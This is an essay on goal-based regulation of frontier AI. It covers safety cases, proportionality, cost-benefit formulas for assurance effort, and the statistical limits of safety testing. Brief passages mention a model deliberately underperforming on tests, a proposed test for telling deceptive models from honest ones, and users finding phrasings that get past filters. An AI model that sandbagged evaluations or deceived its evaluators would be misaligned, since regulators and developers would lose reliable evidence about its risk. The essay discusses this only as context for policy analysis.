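# Matching assurance effort to model risk in goal-based AI regulation

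## Goal-based regulation, safety cases and assurance

Under goal-based safety regulation, the regulator states the outcome a company must show, such as that a reactor or a railway is acceptably safe, and the company chooses how to achieve and prove it. The company usually sets out its proof in a document called a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and many other dangerous industries have since adopted them. In the past few years, researchers, governments and some AI companies have become interested in using safety cases for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones.

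Goal-based regulation appeals to supporters partly because they hope it will reduce the work required for low-risk models. If the law does not fix the tests, a developer (the company that trains a model) could need only a short argument and a few tests when its model can do little harm, but far more when the model is dangerous. Judging whether this hope is realistic requires distinguishing a few concepts that people often confuse.

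### Goals and prescriptive rules

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot, and the government worries that it could help someone make a biological weapon. A prescriptive rule would require the company to test the model on a specified set of virology questions, following a specified protocol, and would bar release if the model scored above a specified mark. A goal-based rule would require only that the company show the model does not pose unacceptable risk. The company might still use the virology questions. It might also run a trial in which volunteers attempt related tasks with and without the model, pay specialists to try to extract dangerous instructions from it, or argue that the model is too small to know enough biology to matter. The company would then have to explain why its results are good enough, a job that falls to the regulator under the prescriptive rule.

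*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which uses the terms "principle-based" and "rule-based" regulation, argues that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce. But rules also date quickly and encourage box-ticking. This could happen with the virology questions. Once the answers appear in training data, or models start working with laboratory software that the questions don't cover, a passing score means much less, but the duty stays the same until someone amends it.

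Goal-based regulation has drawbacks, many of them for the regulator. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, compared it with rule-based regulation and noted that every safety case needs its own review, which is slow and partly subjective, so a poor case will sometimes pass. Outsiders may also struggle to check the regulator's work, because the documents are long, technical and often confidential. For developers, complying with a clear rule is often cheaper than arguing a case, unless the rule demands pointless work. Goal-based regulation may not save money, because a developer that can choose how much to prove must first work out how much is enough and then defend the answer.

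In practice regulators mix goals and rules. Schuett and colleagues describe a spectrum between the two, and they recommend starting near the goal end, with close oversight, while safety practices are immature, then moving towards rules. Their advice rests on disputable assumptions, including that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed requirements. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, has both kinds of provision. Companies that sign it must ensure that the risks from their models are acceptable, using criteria they define and justify themselves. It also lists specific security measures, including encryption of at least 256 bits for stored models, but a signatory may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective.

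### The parts of a safety case

If each company chooses its own method, a regulator needs a common format for judging the results. One such format is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts and sketch each for a hypothetical frontier model.

| Part | What the developer sets out | In the sketch |
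|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, its setting, and the conditions under which the case holds | A model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free online account, with an AI monitor that flags suspected misuse to staff |
| Objective | What "safe enough" means | A chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths |
| Argument | Claims that together imply the objective | The model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, because it crosses none of a list of capability red lines |
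| Evidence | Observable support for the claims | Test results and the scripts behind them, expert consultation on the red lines, a report by outside testers, a forecast of later gains in capability |

The scope also states the model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it (10²⁶ here), and the conditions under which the case expires. The imaginary developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training. Once the model exceeds that margin, the developer has to prepare a new case.

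The sketch uses an inability argument, which is that the model is safe because it could not cause the harm even if it tried. Inability arguments are the easiest to make with existing methods, but they stop working once models are capable enough to cause the harm. A developer must then argue that its safeguards will prevent the harm, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause it. Buhl and colleagues consider the methods for supporting these arguments much less mature.

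No test of a chatbot measures a probability of one in ten million. The tests show, at best, that the model failed certain tasks, and inferring the probability from those failures depends largely on expert judgement about which abilities a catastrophe would require. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would suffice. They expect early safety cases to use looser objectives, such as staying below a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability beyond which the developer must add safeguards or evidence.

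The developer writes the safety case, and someone else reviews it, perhaps a separate team inside the company, an outside auditor or a regulator. The reviewer checks whether the claims are enough to show that the objective is met and whether the evidence supports them, and may rerun some of the tests. For an AI release today, the company's own leadership would normally then make the decision. A nuclear regulator both reviews and decides, because it must approve the safety case before it grants a licence. The developer bears the burden of proof, since everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

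Safety engineers would add that the case should begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues complain that work on frontier AI has concentrated on the moment of release, with developers reasoning that a model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. They compare this with aerospace, where confidence in an aircraft comes from engineering decisions throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one piece of the evidence. The complaint seems fair, although Buhl and colleagues do call for drafting the case during development and updating it afterwards. An estimate of effort that counts only the weeks before release will therefore miss much of the work in a full safety case.

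As of late 2026, no law on frontier or general-purpose models in the EU or the US states appears to require a full safety case. The duties common to the nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* are to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. But several regimes make developers document and justify their own risk management. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Signatories of the EU code must give regulators "a detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable.

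The global rules for driverless vehicles that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 centre on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Automotive Fleet reported that California now requires a safety case too, together with at least 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles. The mileage minimum is a prescriptive rule added to a goal-based one.

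### Safety measures and assurance

Safety measures change what can go wrong with a model. Examples include training it to refuse questions about pathogens, filtering what users type, and locking the servers that hold it. Assurance is justified confidence that the system is safe. It comes from other work, such as attacking the filter to see whether it holds, asking outsiders to check the results, and writing down why the results are good enough. Assurance effort is the time, skill, testing and independent review that this work takes. The EU code formally separates safety measures from assurance, with safety and security measures under two of its commitments and the report that justifies them under another.

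A system can be safe without a safety case, or dangerous despite having one. Suppose a university group releases a tiny model that translates weather reports and never tests it for anything dangerous. The model is almost certainly safe, but the group has no safety case. Now suppose a large company submits a 600-page safety case for a powerful and dangerous model, and the whole argument rests on tests in which the model deliberately underperformed.

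Feakins and colleagues explain that "paper safety", as safety engineers call it, results when a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. Some critics go further and think safety cases give false comfort because an adequate one is so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues report this criticism and concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Practitioners' opinion is some evidence, but it may be biased because their profession is built around the method.

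Safety measures and assurance overlap in practice. When outside testers find a phrasing that gets past the filter, the discovery is part of assurance and the repair is a safety measure. A developer that cuts back on testing will find and fix fewer of these weaknesses and is more likely to release an unsafe model without knowing it, even though the cut removes no existing safeguard and does not immediately make the model more dangerous.

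### Risk with and without safeguards

Risk has two components, the likelihood of a harm and its severity. Signatories to the EU code are expected to estimate both, and can use anything from a label such as "moderate" to a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them.

Suppose that a model with no safeguards would create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 0.001 × 1,000, or one death a year. This is the unmitigated risk. Now suppose the developer adds filters and identity checks that cut the chance of an attack by 99%. The chance falls to 1 in 100,000 and the expected toll to 0.01 deaths a year. That is the remaining risk, which engineers often call residual risk. It would still be a hundred times too high for the objective in the sketch above. (Multiplying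 is a convenience and it hides things. One certain death every year has the same expected toll as the unprotected model, and few people would regulate the two alike.)

Somebody also has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. The sketch uses a fixed limit. British safety law adds a duty to bring risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

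An inability argument is a claim about unmitigated risk, so a developer with a good one has little need to discuss its filters. But the lower figure in the example depends on the safeguards cutting the chance by 99%. If they cut it by only 90%, the remaining risk is 1 in 10,000, ten times what the developer believed. For this reason, the EU code calls for deeper testing of safeguards when the verdict on a model depends more on them. Signatories must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when evaluators have drawn out the model's abilities as fully as they can.

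### Four things that can follow risk

Proportionality is the principle that regulatory demands should rise and fall with risk. Lawmakers can apply it to at least four different things:

- **Who is covered.** The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models.
- **What safeguards the developer needs.** Under the EU code a company may phase in security measures as a model's abilities grow, and it owes none of them for a model weaker than one that anybody can already download.
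- **How much proof the developer owes.** Two companies might both have to install the same filter. One could simply describe how it works, while the other would have to let outside experts attack it for a month and report what they found.
- **How closely the regulator looks.** An official can file a company's report after a quick reading, or spend weeks rerunning the tests in it.

In this discussion of goal-based regulation, "proportionality" means that assurance effort, or how much proof a developer must provide, should rise and fall with risk. Official texts do not always separate this from how strong the safeguards should be. One recital of the EU code covers both, saying that scrutiny in assessing and reducing risk should be proportionate, "in particular the level of detail in documentation and reporting".

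Confusing the effects of compute thresholds with those of goal-based regulation makes the case for goal-based regulation look stronger than it is. A start-up whose model falls below a threshold may not have to write anything, but that exemption comes from the threshold and would be the same if the rules above it were entirely prescriptive. Concessions for small companies should also be distinguished from adjustments for model risk. The EU code lets smaller signatories give less detail in their reports to reflect their size and capacity, but a company's size is a poor guide to what its model can do.

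## The argument for matching assurance to risk

The argument that goal-based regulation lets assurance effort follow risk has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The law fixes an outcome, such as acceptable risk, and leaves the procedure to the developer.
2. A developer needs less argument and evidence to show that outcome for a lower-risk model.
3. Someone can tell roughly how risky a model is before anyone has done the full work.
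4. Developers will do as much work as the risk level calls for.
5. Therefore, a single regime can be strict with dangerous models and light on the rest.

Suppose a law requires only that developers keep the chance of their model contributing to a biological attack acceptably low. A company whose model identifies birds in photographs could show this in one page by explaining that the model outputs only species names. A company whose chatbot answers advanced virology questions might need months of trials and attempts to bypass its filters. The same requirement covers both companies, so the law doesn't need an exemption for bird identification.

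Applying the argument to small developers requires the further premise that they mostly build low-risk models. This is often true, because the most capable general-purpose models are very expensive to train. But a small company could build a model specialised in designing proteins, and it would then have to do a lot of assurance work under any regime that closely matches effort to risk.

### Objections to the premises

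Premise 1 describes a purely goal-based regime, but most real regimes also include fixed requirements. California's mileage minimum for driverless vehicles applies even to a company whose safety case would be convincing without it. Such requirements set a minimum amount of assurance work, however low the risk.

The idea that lower risk needs less proof (premise 2) is easy to illustrate. In NCC Group's *Goal-Based Regulation*, a consultant at the security firm compares a driverless shuttle that stays inside a business park, in daylight and fair weather, with a taxi that drives on British roads at all hours. The shuttle is a much easier thing to argue about. But the consultant also warns against treating goal-based regulation as a loosening, because regulators who set goals end up asking for more. Under the UN's rules on vehicle cybersecurity, for example, a manufacturer needs more than a successful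 hacking test. It has to show how it chose what to test, what it did with the findings, and how it manages such risks in general. Some of that work would probably be the same for a simple vehicle as for a complicated one. (NCC Group advises companies on this kind of work, so it has some reason to stress how much of it there is.)

Another objection to premise 2 is that assurance effort should depend on how poorly a model is understood, as well as on its risk. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) count poor understanding of a system as a source of risk. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, whose seals had eroded unexpectedly on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Feynman argued that because nobody fully understood the erosion, the earlier flights did not guarantee that the next one would be safe. By the same reasoning, a developer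 might have to provide a lot of evidence for a model that has done no harm, only because it is unlike anything people have studied.

Premise 3 looks circular, since finding out how risky a model is can take much of the work that developers of low-risk models hope to avoid. Supporters can reply that a rough early sort is enough. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, five of them dangerous, and fully assessing each one takes 1,000 hours, or 100,000 hours in total. Now suppose a 20-hour screening test flags four of the five dangerous models and, by mistake, ten of the 95 harmless ones. Screening all 100 models takes 2,000 hours and fully assessing the 14 flagged ones takes 14,000, so the total falls by 84% to 16,000 hours. But one dangerous model receives only the 20-hour screening. Whether the saving is worth it depends largely on how much harm that model could do, which is unknown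 because it was never fully assessed.

Lawmakers already use a screen like this. Schuett and colleagues describe training compute as an initial filter. Developers whose models exceed a compute threshold must assess them in depth, and the results determine whether they have further obligations. They add that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. Sorting models by risk is also harder because abilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so a developer may not know its model's risk level at the design stage, when safety engineers want the safety case to begin.

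Better risk estimates may not be available. Raman, Madkour and colleagues warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad plausible range when a regulator wants a clear threshold. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues say in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) that regulators lack methods for determining when requiring an evaluation is proportionate, and so risk protecting the public too little or burdening developers too much. The EU's AI Office co-wrote that paper, and officials wrote in the European Commission's announcement of it, *New paper in Science* (2026), that deciding how much testing is enough "is not straightforward".

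Premise 4 depends on incentives. A developer that chooses its own method also chooses how thoroughly to look for risks, and it pays for that work while other people bear much of the risk. Schuett and colleagues note that principles can lead companies to do too much as well as too little.

### Who holds the view

The main proposals for AI support strict assurance for high-risk models much more clearly than light assurance for low-risk ones. Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases for the highest-risk systems. They list several conditions that favour safety cases over rules, including high risk, a small number of covered developers, and developers rich enough to absorb the cost. They think the frontier AI industry is likely to meet the last two conditions, and call high risk "possible" because experts disagree about it.

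They also suggest that regulators could keep replacing safety cases with precise rules as the frontier moves. Companies at the frontier would use their safety cases to work out how to make a model of a given capability safe. Regulators would then turn the best practices into rules for later models of similar capability. A small company that reached the same level two years later would follow those rules and might never write a safety case. This scheme gives prescriptive rules to developers behind the frontier, which is nearly the reverse of the argument above.

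Feakins and colleagues object to a similar proposal, by Joshua Clymer and others, to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards. They say that safety cases belong to a regulatory tradition based on flexibility and context-specific arguments, and that turning them into rules undermines their purpose. This is a good objection to fixing the rules for new and poorly understood models, but it is weaker for models that people have understood for years, because the regulator would learn little from a new argument about each one.

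Schuett and colleagues' advice to start with principles applies only to frontier developers. They say the vast majority of AI systems pose smaller and better understood risks and warrant "a less onerous approach". Their recommendation rests on seven assumptions, and they accept that heavier use of rules might be preferable if any of these is in doubt.

| Assumption | Why it seems true at the frontier | How well it carries over to a small developer of low-risk models |
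|---|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and changing quickly | Models gain new abilities, and new risks come with them | Badly, if the model resembles older ones |
| Many safety practices are immature | Tests for dangerous capabilities have no settled best practice | Partly, but the developer needs fewer of these practices |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | They employ leading researchers and have full access to their models | Badly, because few small companies have a safety research team |
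| Developers' incentives diverge from the public interest | Competition pushes them to underinvest in safety | Fairly well, though less is at stake |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Much of the expertise is in industry | Less well, because familiar models are easier to learn about |
| Regulators are better at judging company practices than at writing detailed rules | They can ask outside experts to help judge a safety case | Less well, once a standard practice exists to copy into a rule |
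| Developers can handle regulatory uncertainty | They have millions of customers and valuations in the billions | Badly |

OpenAI or Google can handle uncertainty by hiring lawyers and waiting for a regulator to decide, but a company of five people might well prefer a checklist. If Schuett and colleagues are right about when principles work best, small developers of low-risk models are among those for whom rules look most attractive, even though goal-based regulation is supposed to benefit them.

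Wasil and colleagues apply "affirmative safety" only to highly capable systems that pose risks to society as a whole. Regulators would set an acceptable level of risk for each category of harm, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. Their illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens national security or democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for.

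The evidence could cover a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and the company's security and emergency planning. One suggested test would mix deceptive models with honest ones that behave identically, and the developer would have to tell them apart by examining their internals. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on how models work internally had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. A standard this demanding makes sense only for models that could do enormous damage, so it would be absurd to apply it to the bird-identification company.

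Other proposals also focus on the most advanced or highest-risk models. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme for government approval of the highest-risk models before development and deployment. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argue that safety cases can help developers of frontier AI demonstrate safety to decision-makers.

Few writers seem to claim outright that goal-based regulation will reduce the burden on small developers, and Buhl and colleagues do not. The EU code's reporting concession for smaller signatories comes fairly close, but it depends on company size.

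### Rules can follow risk too

Prescriptive regulation can also be light on low risks. American laboratories that handle microbes follow a manual from two federal health agencies, which sorts biological agents into Biosafety Levels. Each level comes with specific containment measures, down to where to put the sinks for handwashing. A laboratory that works with baker's yeast owes far less than one that works with Ebola, and neither has to argue about how much is enough. Schuett and colleagues, who give the manual as an example of rule-based regulation, point out that both rules and principles are compatible with regulation based on risk. (The biosafety scheme was also the model for the AI Safety Levels that Anthropic uses in its own safety policy.)

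The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI in a similar way, from minimal-risk uses, which carry light obligations, to systems that pose unacceptable risks, which it bans. According to *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, this is partly meant to avoid undue burdens on low-risk AI. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Martin Ebers describes the Act's approach as a legislative technique for promoting proportionate duties.

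EU law requires every EU measure to be proportionate, whether lawmakers write it as a goal or as a rule. Mougán and colleagues explain that a measure must be suitable (at least minimally effective in pursuing a legitimate aim), necessary (no less restrictive measure would be equally effective) and balanced (its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit). A rule requiring 1,000 hours of biological testing for a model that identifies birds would probably be neither necessary nor balanced.

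Graded rules do not refute any of the four premises, but they would let a regime be strict with dangerous models and light on the rest without being goal-based. Supporters of goal-based regulation therefore have to explain what goals add to a well-designed set of tiers and exemptions.

### What goals add to tiers

Goals might allow finer grading than tiers do. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe if it had no safeguards should get 100 hours of assurance, and that every tenfold rise in the chance calls for another 300 hours. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance should then get 700 hours. Now suppose the law has two tiers and requires 100 hours below a 1 in 10,000 chance and 1,000 hours at or above it. A model just under the line gets 600 hours too few and a model just over it gets 300 too many, although they are almost equally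 dangerous. A perfect goal-based regime would require about 700 hours for both.

Lawmakers could remove most of this error by adding tiers. If each tier covered a tenfold range of risk and required the hours of assurance suited to the middle of that range, every model would get within 150 hours of the right amount.

The difficulty of measuring risk matters more. If evaluators can say only that the chance lies somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the right amount of assurance effort could be anything from 400 to 1,000 hours, and nobody can use the precision of continuous grading. Raman and colleagues warn about broad ranges, which suggests that regulators will often be in this position with catastrophic risks. Finer grading is more useful for frequent harms that people can count, such as collisions on a busy shuttle route.

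Goals have a larger advantage over rules when risk depends on facts that lawmakers did not foresee. Rule writers must choose the relevant features in advance, so, as Schuett and colleagues note, rules often cover too much or too little. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had this trouble with its detailed early rules for power plants, which did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, yet critics considered them overly burdensome. From the 1990s, the Commission moved towards principles.

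ESM3, a large AI model for biology, may be a current example. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) found the AI Act ambiguous about how far its duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk apply to models like this one. They compared ESM3 with the steps that lead to biological harm and concluded that the duties should apply, which would require its provider to assess and reduce the risk of misuse. If every developer had a duty to keep risk acceptable, ESM3's legal category would hardly matter.

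But the AI Act's duties for these models already leave developers a good deal of choice about method. The uncertainty over ESM3 comes from the definition of who owes the duties, and making the duties more goal-based would not settle it. Lawmakers have to apply the goal widely to catch dangers they did not foresee, so even the bird-identification company must write its page. Writing the page takes little effort, but the company also has to know that a page is enough. A cautious company may pay a lawyer to find out, an expense that a clear exemption would spare it.

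## Why higher stakes call for more evidence

The premise that a lower-risk model needs less evidence has so far rested on examples, such as the company that identifies birds. Two short calculations support it more generally. One gives the amount of checking that is worth paying for, and the other gives the number of tests a developer needs to show that failures are rare. Both are illustrations and don't predict what a real assessment would cost. Higher stakes justify more work in both calculations, but the amount of extra work differs enormously between them.

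### How much checking is worth paying for

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could cause a disaster costing L dollars. With no assurance work, the chance of this is p0. The developer can buy e person-months of assurance at c dollars each, which lowers the chance because the developer repairs the faults it finds or holds the model back. Assume that each extra month removes the same share of whatever chance remains, so that after e months the chance is p0·exp(−k·e), where k measures how productive the work is. The total expected cost is then:

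c·e + p0·exp(−k·e)·L

More effort raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when a little more effort would cost exactly as much as it saves, which happens at:

e* = (1/k)·ln(k·p0·L/c)

If k·p0·L is no greater than c, even the first hour of work costs at least as much as it saves, so the best amount of effort is zero.

Suppose k is 0.5 per person-month (each person-month removes about 39% of the remaining chance of disaster), p0 is 1%, and c is $50,000. If the disaster would cost $10 million, the work initially reduces the expected loss by $50,000 per person-month, which only matches its cost, so no extra effort is justified. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the optimal amount of work is 2·ln(1,000), or about 13.8 person-months. That costs about $690,000 and cuts the chance of disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, so the expected loss falls from $100 million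 to $100,000.

A loss a thousand times larger therefore justifies a little over one person-year of work, and every further tenfold rise adds only 4.6 person-months. (L has to be the loss to everyone, since a developer that expected to bear a thousandth of the $10 billion would put $10 million into the formula and do nothing.)

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies the same exponential curve to the risk that AI causes human extinction. He assumes that some of this risk will remain however much society spends. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP. Halving the starting risk lowers the best level of spending to 8.3%. Jones also finds cases in which spending nothing is best, mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

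His irreducible risk also matters for a single release. If assurance could remove at most half of the 1% chance in the $10 billion example, the optimal effort would fall only slightly, to 12.4 person-months. But the remaining chance would be about 1 in 200, with an expected loss of $50 million. More checking would then reduce the risk very little, and the developer would have to consider whether to release the model at all, a question the formula leaves out.

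The assumption that every month removes the same share of the risk may also be too optimistic. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives test data from a command and control system whose faults engineers fixed as they appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find common faults first, so later fixes remove rarer ones and improve the system less.

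In those figures, the failure rate was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of testing time. If the chance of disaster fell with effort in the same way, the optimal amount of effort would grow with the two-thirds power of the loss, so a loss a thousand times larger would justify a hundred times the work. The figures come from only one program, though Littlewood and Strigini say they saw diminishing returns consistently. Higher stakes justify more effort under either curve, but the very slow growth in the first calculation depends on its exponential curve.

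### How many tests show that failures are rare

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1−p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be 5% or less, so that a system that bad would rarely pass by luck. This takes about 3/p trials. The tester therefore needs about 3,000 failure-free trials to show that the rate is below one in a thousand, and 3 million to show that it is below one in a million. If one trial fails, the same claim takes about 4.7/p trials.

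The number of tests needed rises so fast because passing a test is weak evidence when failures are rare. A system that fails once in a million uses and one that fails once in ten million will both almost certainly pass the next thousand tests, so the results barely help tell them apart.

Three million automated prompts may be affordable, since they would cost $30,000 at a cent each. But a one-in-a-million failure rate is not very low for a popular chatbot. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, so a billion queries would produce about 1,000 failures. That may be tolerable if a failure is a rude answer. If one failure could cause a disaster, the developer might want at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of any failure in the billion queries, which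 would require about 300 trillion clean trials.

At the best level of effort in the cost formula, the remaining expected loss is always c/k, or $100,000 with these numbers, so the remaining chance of disaster is $100,000 divided by L. The last column below applies the 3/p rule to that chance, as if each trial could reproduce an entire release.

| Loss from a disaster | Chance remaining at the best effort | Best effort, in person-months | Failure-free trials needed to show that chance |
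|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 100 | 0 | 300 |
| $100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 4.6 | 3,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 30,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 13.8 | 300,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10 million | 23.0 | 30 million |

If the possible loss grows tenfold, the acceptable chance of it shrinks tenfold. The cost formula assumes that each tenfold cut in that chance takes the same 4.6 months, so effort grows with the logarithm of the loss. Under the 3/p rule, showing that the chance is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, so testing grows in proportion to the loss. Effort can grow as slowly as the third column shows only if the developer has a better way of gaining confidence than running more tests.

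### Where testing runs out

In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the target is a yearly chance below one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Showing this by testing alone would take 30 million years without such an event. Each year must include the whole deployment with all its users, so running extra copies of the model helps only if each copy has its own simulated public. A thousand simulated deployments running in parallel in real time would still need 30,000 years.

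The target is stricter than the cost formula would recommend. Jones uses $10 million as a standard American value for a life, which makes 1,000 deaths a $10 billion loss. If the release lasts a year, the formula recommends reducing the chance of that loss to 1 in 100,000. Reaching the target of 1 in 10 million would take another 9.2 person-months and cost about $460,000, but would reduce the expected loss by only about $99,000. Someone could defend the target by arguing that 1,000 deaths at once are worse than 1,000 separate ones, or that developers should leave a margin for error.

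Very strict targets are common in aviation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a system at this limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

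Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that engineers testing a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten. Slow systems are an exception, because a system that receives one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second.

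Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a test with no failures. Someone who starts with no other information and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another 1,000 without failing. To expect a million hours without failure after such a short test, they would essentially have to have expected that before the test.

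Computing has since become much cheaper. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers could now simulate far more testing, but thought the doubt would then move to the test equipment and the method of deciding whether each result was correct. This is a serious problem for chatbots, because another AI model often grades the answers. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers, the developer needs twice as many clean trials to support the same claim.

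The point at which testing stops working depends on the system and the budget. They also rejected the idea, which some readers had attributed to them, that this point is a fixed number such as one in 10,000. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) is somewhat more optimistic and argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

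Other kinds of evidence also have limits. If a company's development method has produced ten very reliable products out of ten, and nobody knew anything about the method beforehand, a standard formula gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of being as good. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of falling short is far higher than one in ten million. Mathematical proofs can cover every possible input, but they apply to a formal description of the system, which may leave out something important about the world. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining a good track record with a long test without failures would justify only a little more confidence than the test alone.

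One remedy they discuss is to depend less on the software. British nuclear guidance at the time told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant with a stricter target needed separate protection as well.

At the highest stakes, a developer cannot get enough evidence by repeating the same tests. It needs a different kind of argument, such as an inability argument or a claim that safeguards would block an attempt to cause a disaster. These arguments depend on experts' views of what a disaster would require, and no number of trials can make up for a mistake in those views. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, similarly expect expert judgement to remain important in safety cases because claims about safety are rarely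 certain.

### Multiplying larger probabilities

A developer might avoid millions of tests by breaking a rare disaster into several more common events. Suppose a chatbot has two filters, and each misses one harmful request in 1,000. About 3,000 trials per filter without a miss could support that rate. If the filters fail independently, both will miss the same request only once in a million, which would take 3 million trials to show directly. But if the same odd phrasing gets past both filters, they could both miss as many as one request in 1,000.

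Aerospace engineers tried this with software, hoping that programs written by separate teams would make different mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for everybody. Butler and Finelli warn that moderate testing may not reveal the problem. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure.

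Multiplying probabilities works better when testers can measure how close each result comes to the disaster. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that make a model write extremely long or repetitive answers. Their method finds prompts that produce fairly long answers, searches near them for prompts that produce longer ones, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. It can estimate the chance of extreme answers with as few as 200 evaluations.

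If each step has a one-in-ten chance, six steps reach one in a million, so the work can grow with the logarithm of rarity, much as it does in the cost formula. But the method needs a scale with many points. The length of an answer is one such scale, but no obvious scale runs smoothly from an ordinary chemistry question to a successful attack.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that how much assurance a test provides can depend heavily on whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure. The paper reanalyses a published test of two early Gemini models on a task with four milestones. Each model started ten times from just before each milestone and failed all 40 attempts. From these results, the paper calculates how many attempts a deployed agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.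 If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, it could make only ten.

### Assumptions that fail for AI

The 3/p rule holds only if the trials resemble real use. Engineers can record what an aircraft's sensors detect on thousands of flights, but a chatbot's users keep inventing new requests, and some users try to make it fail. A random sample of last month's conversations may include nobody willing to spend weeks looking for a way past the filters.

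Developers have made some progress in predicting how models behave in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that gives a new model real conversations from an earlier deployment and examines its replies. According to The Decoder, the method was right 92% of the time about whether unwanted behaviour would become more or less common. But Eshra and colleagues note that the method becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough, so it is weakest for the events that would matter most in a safety case for a dangerous model.

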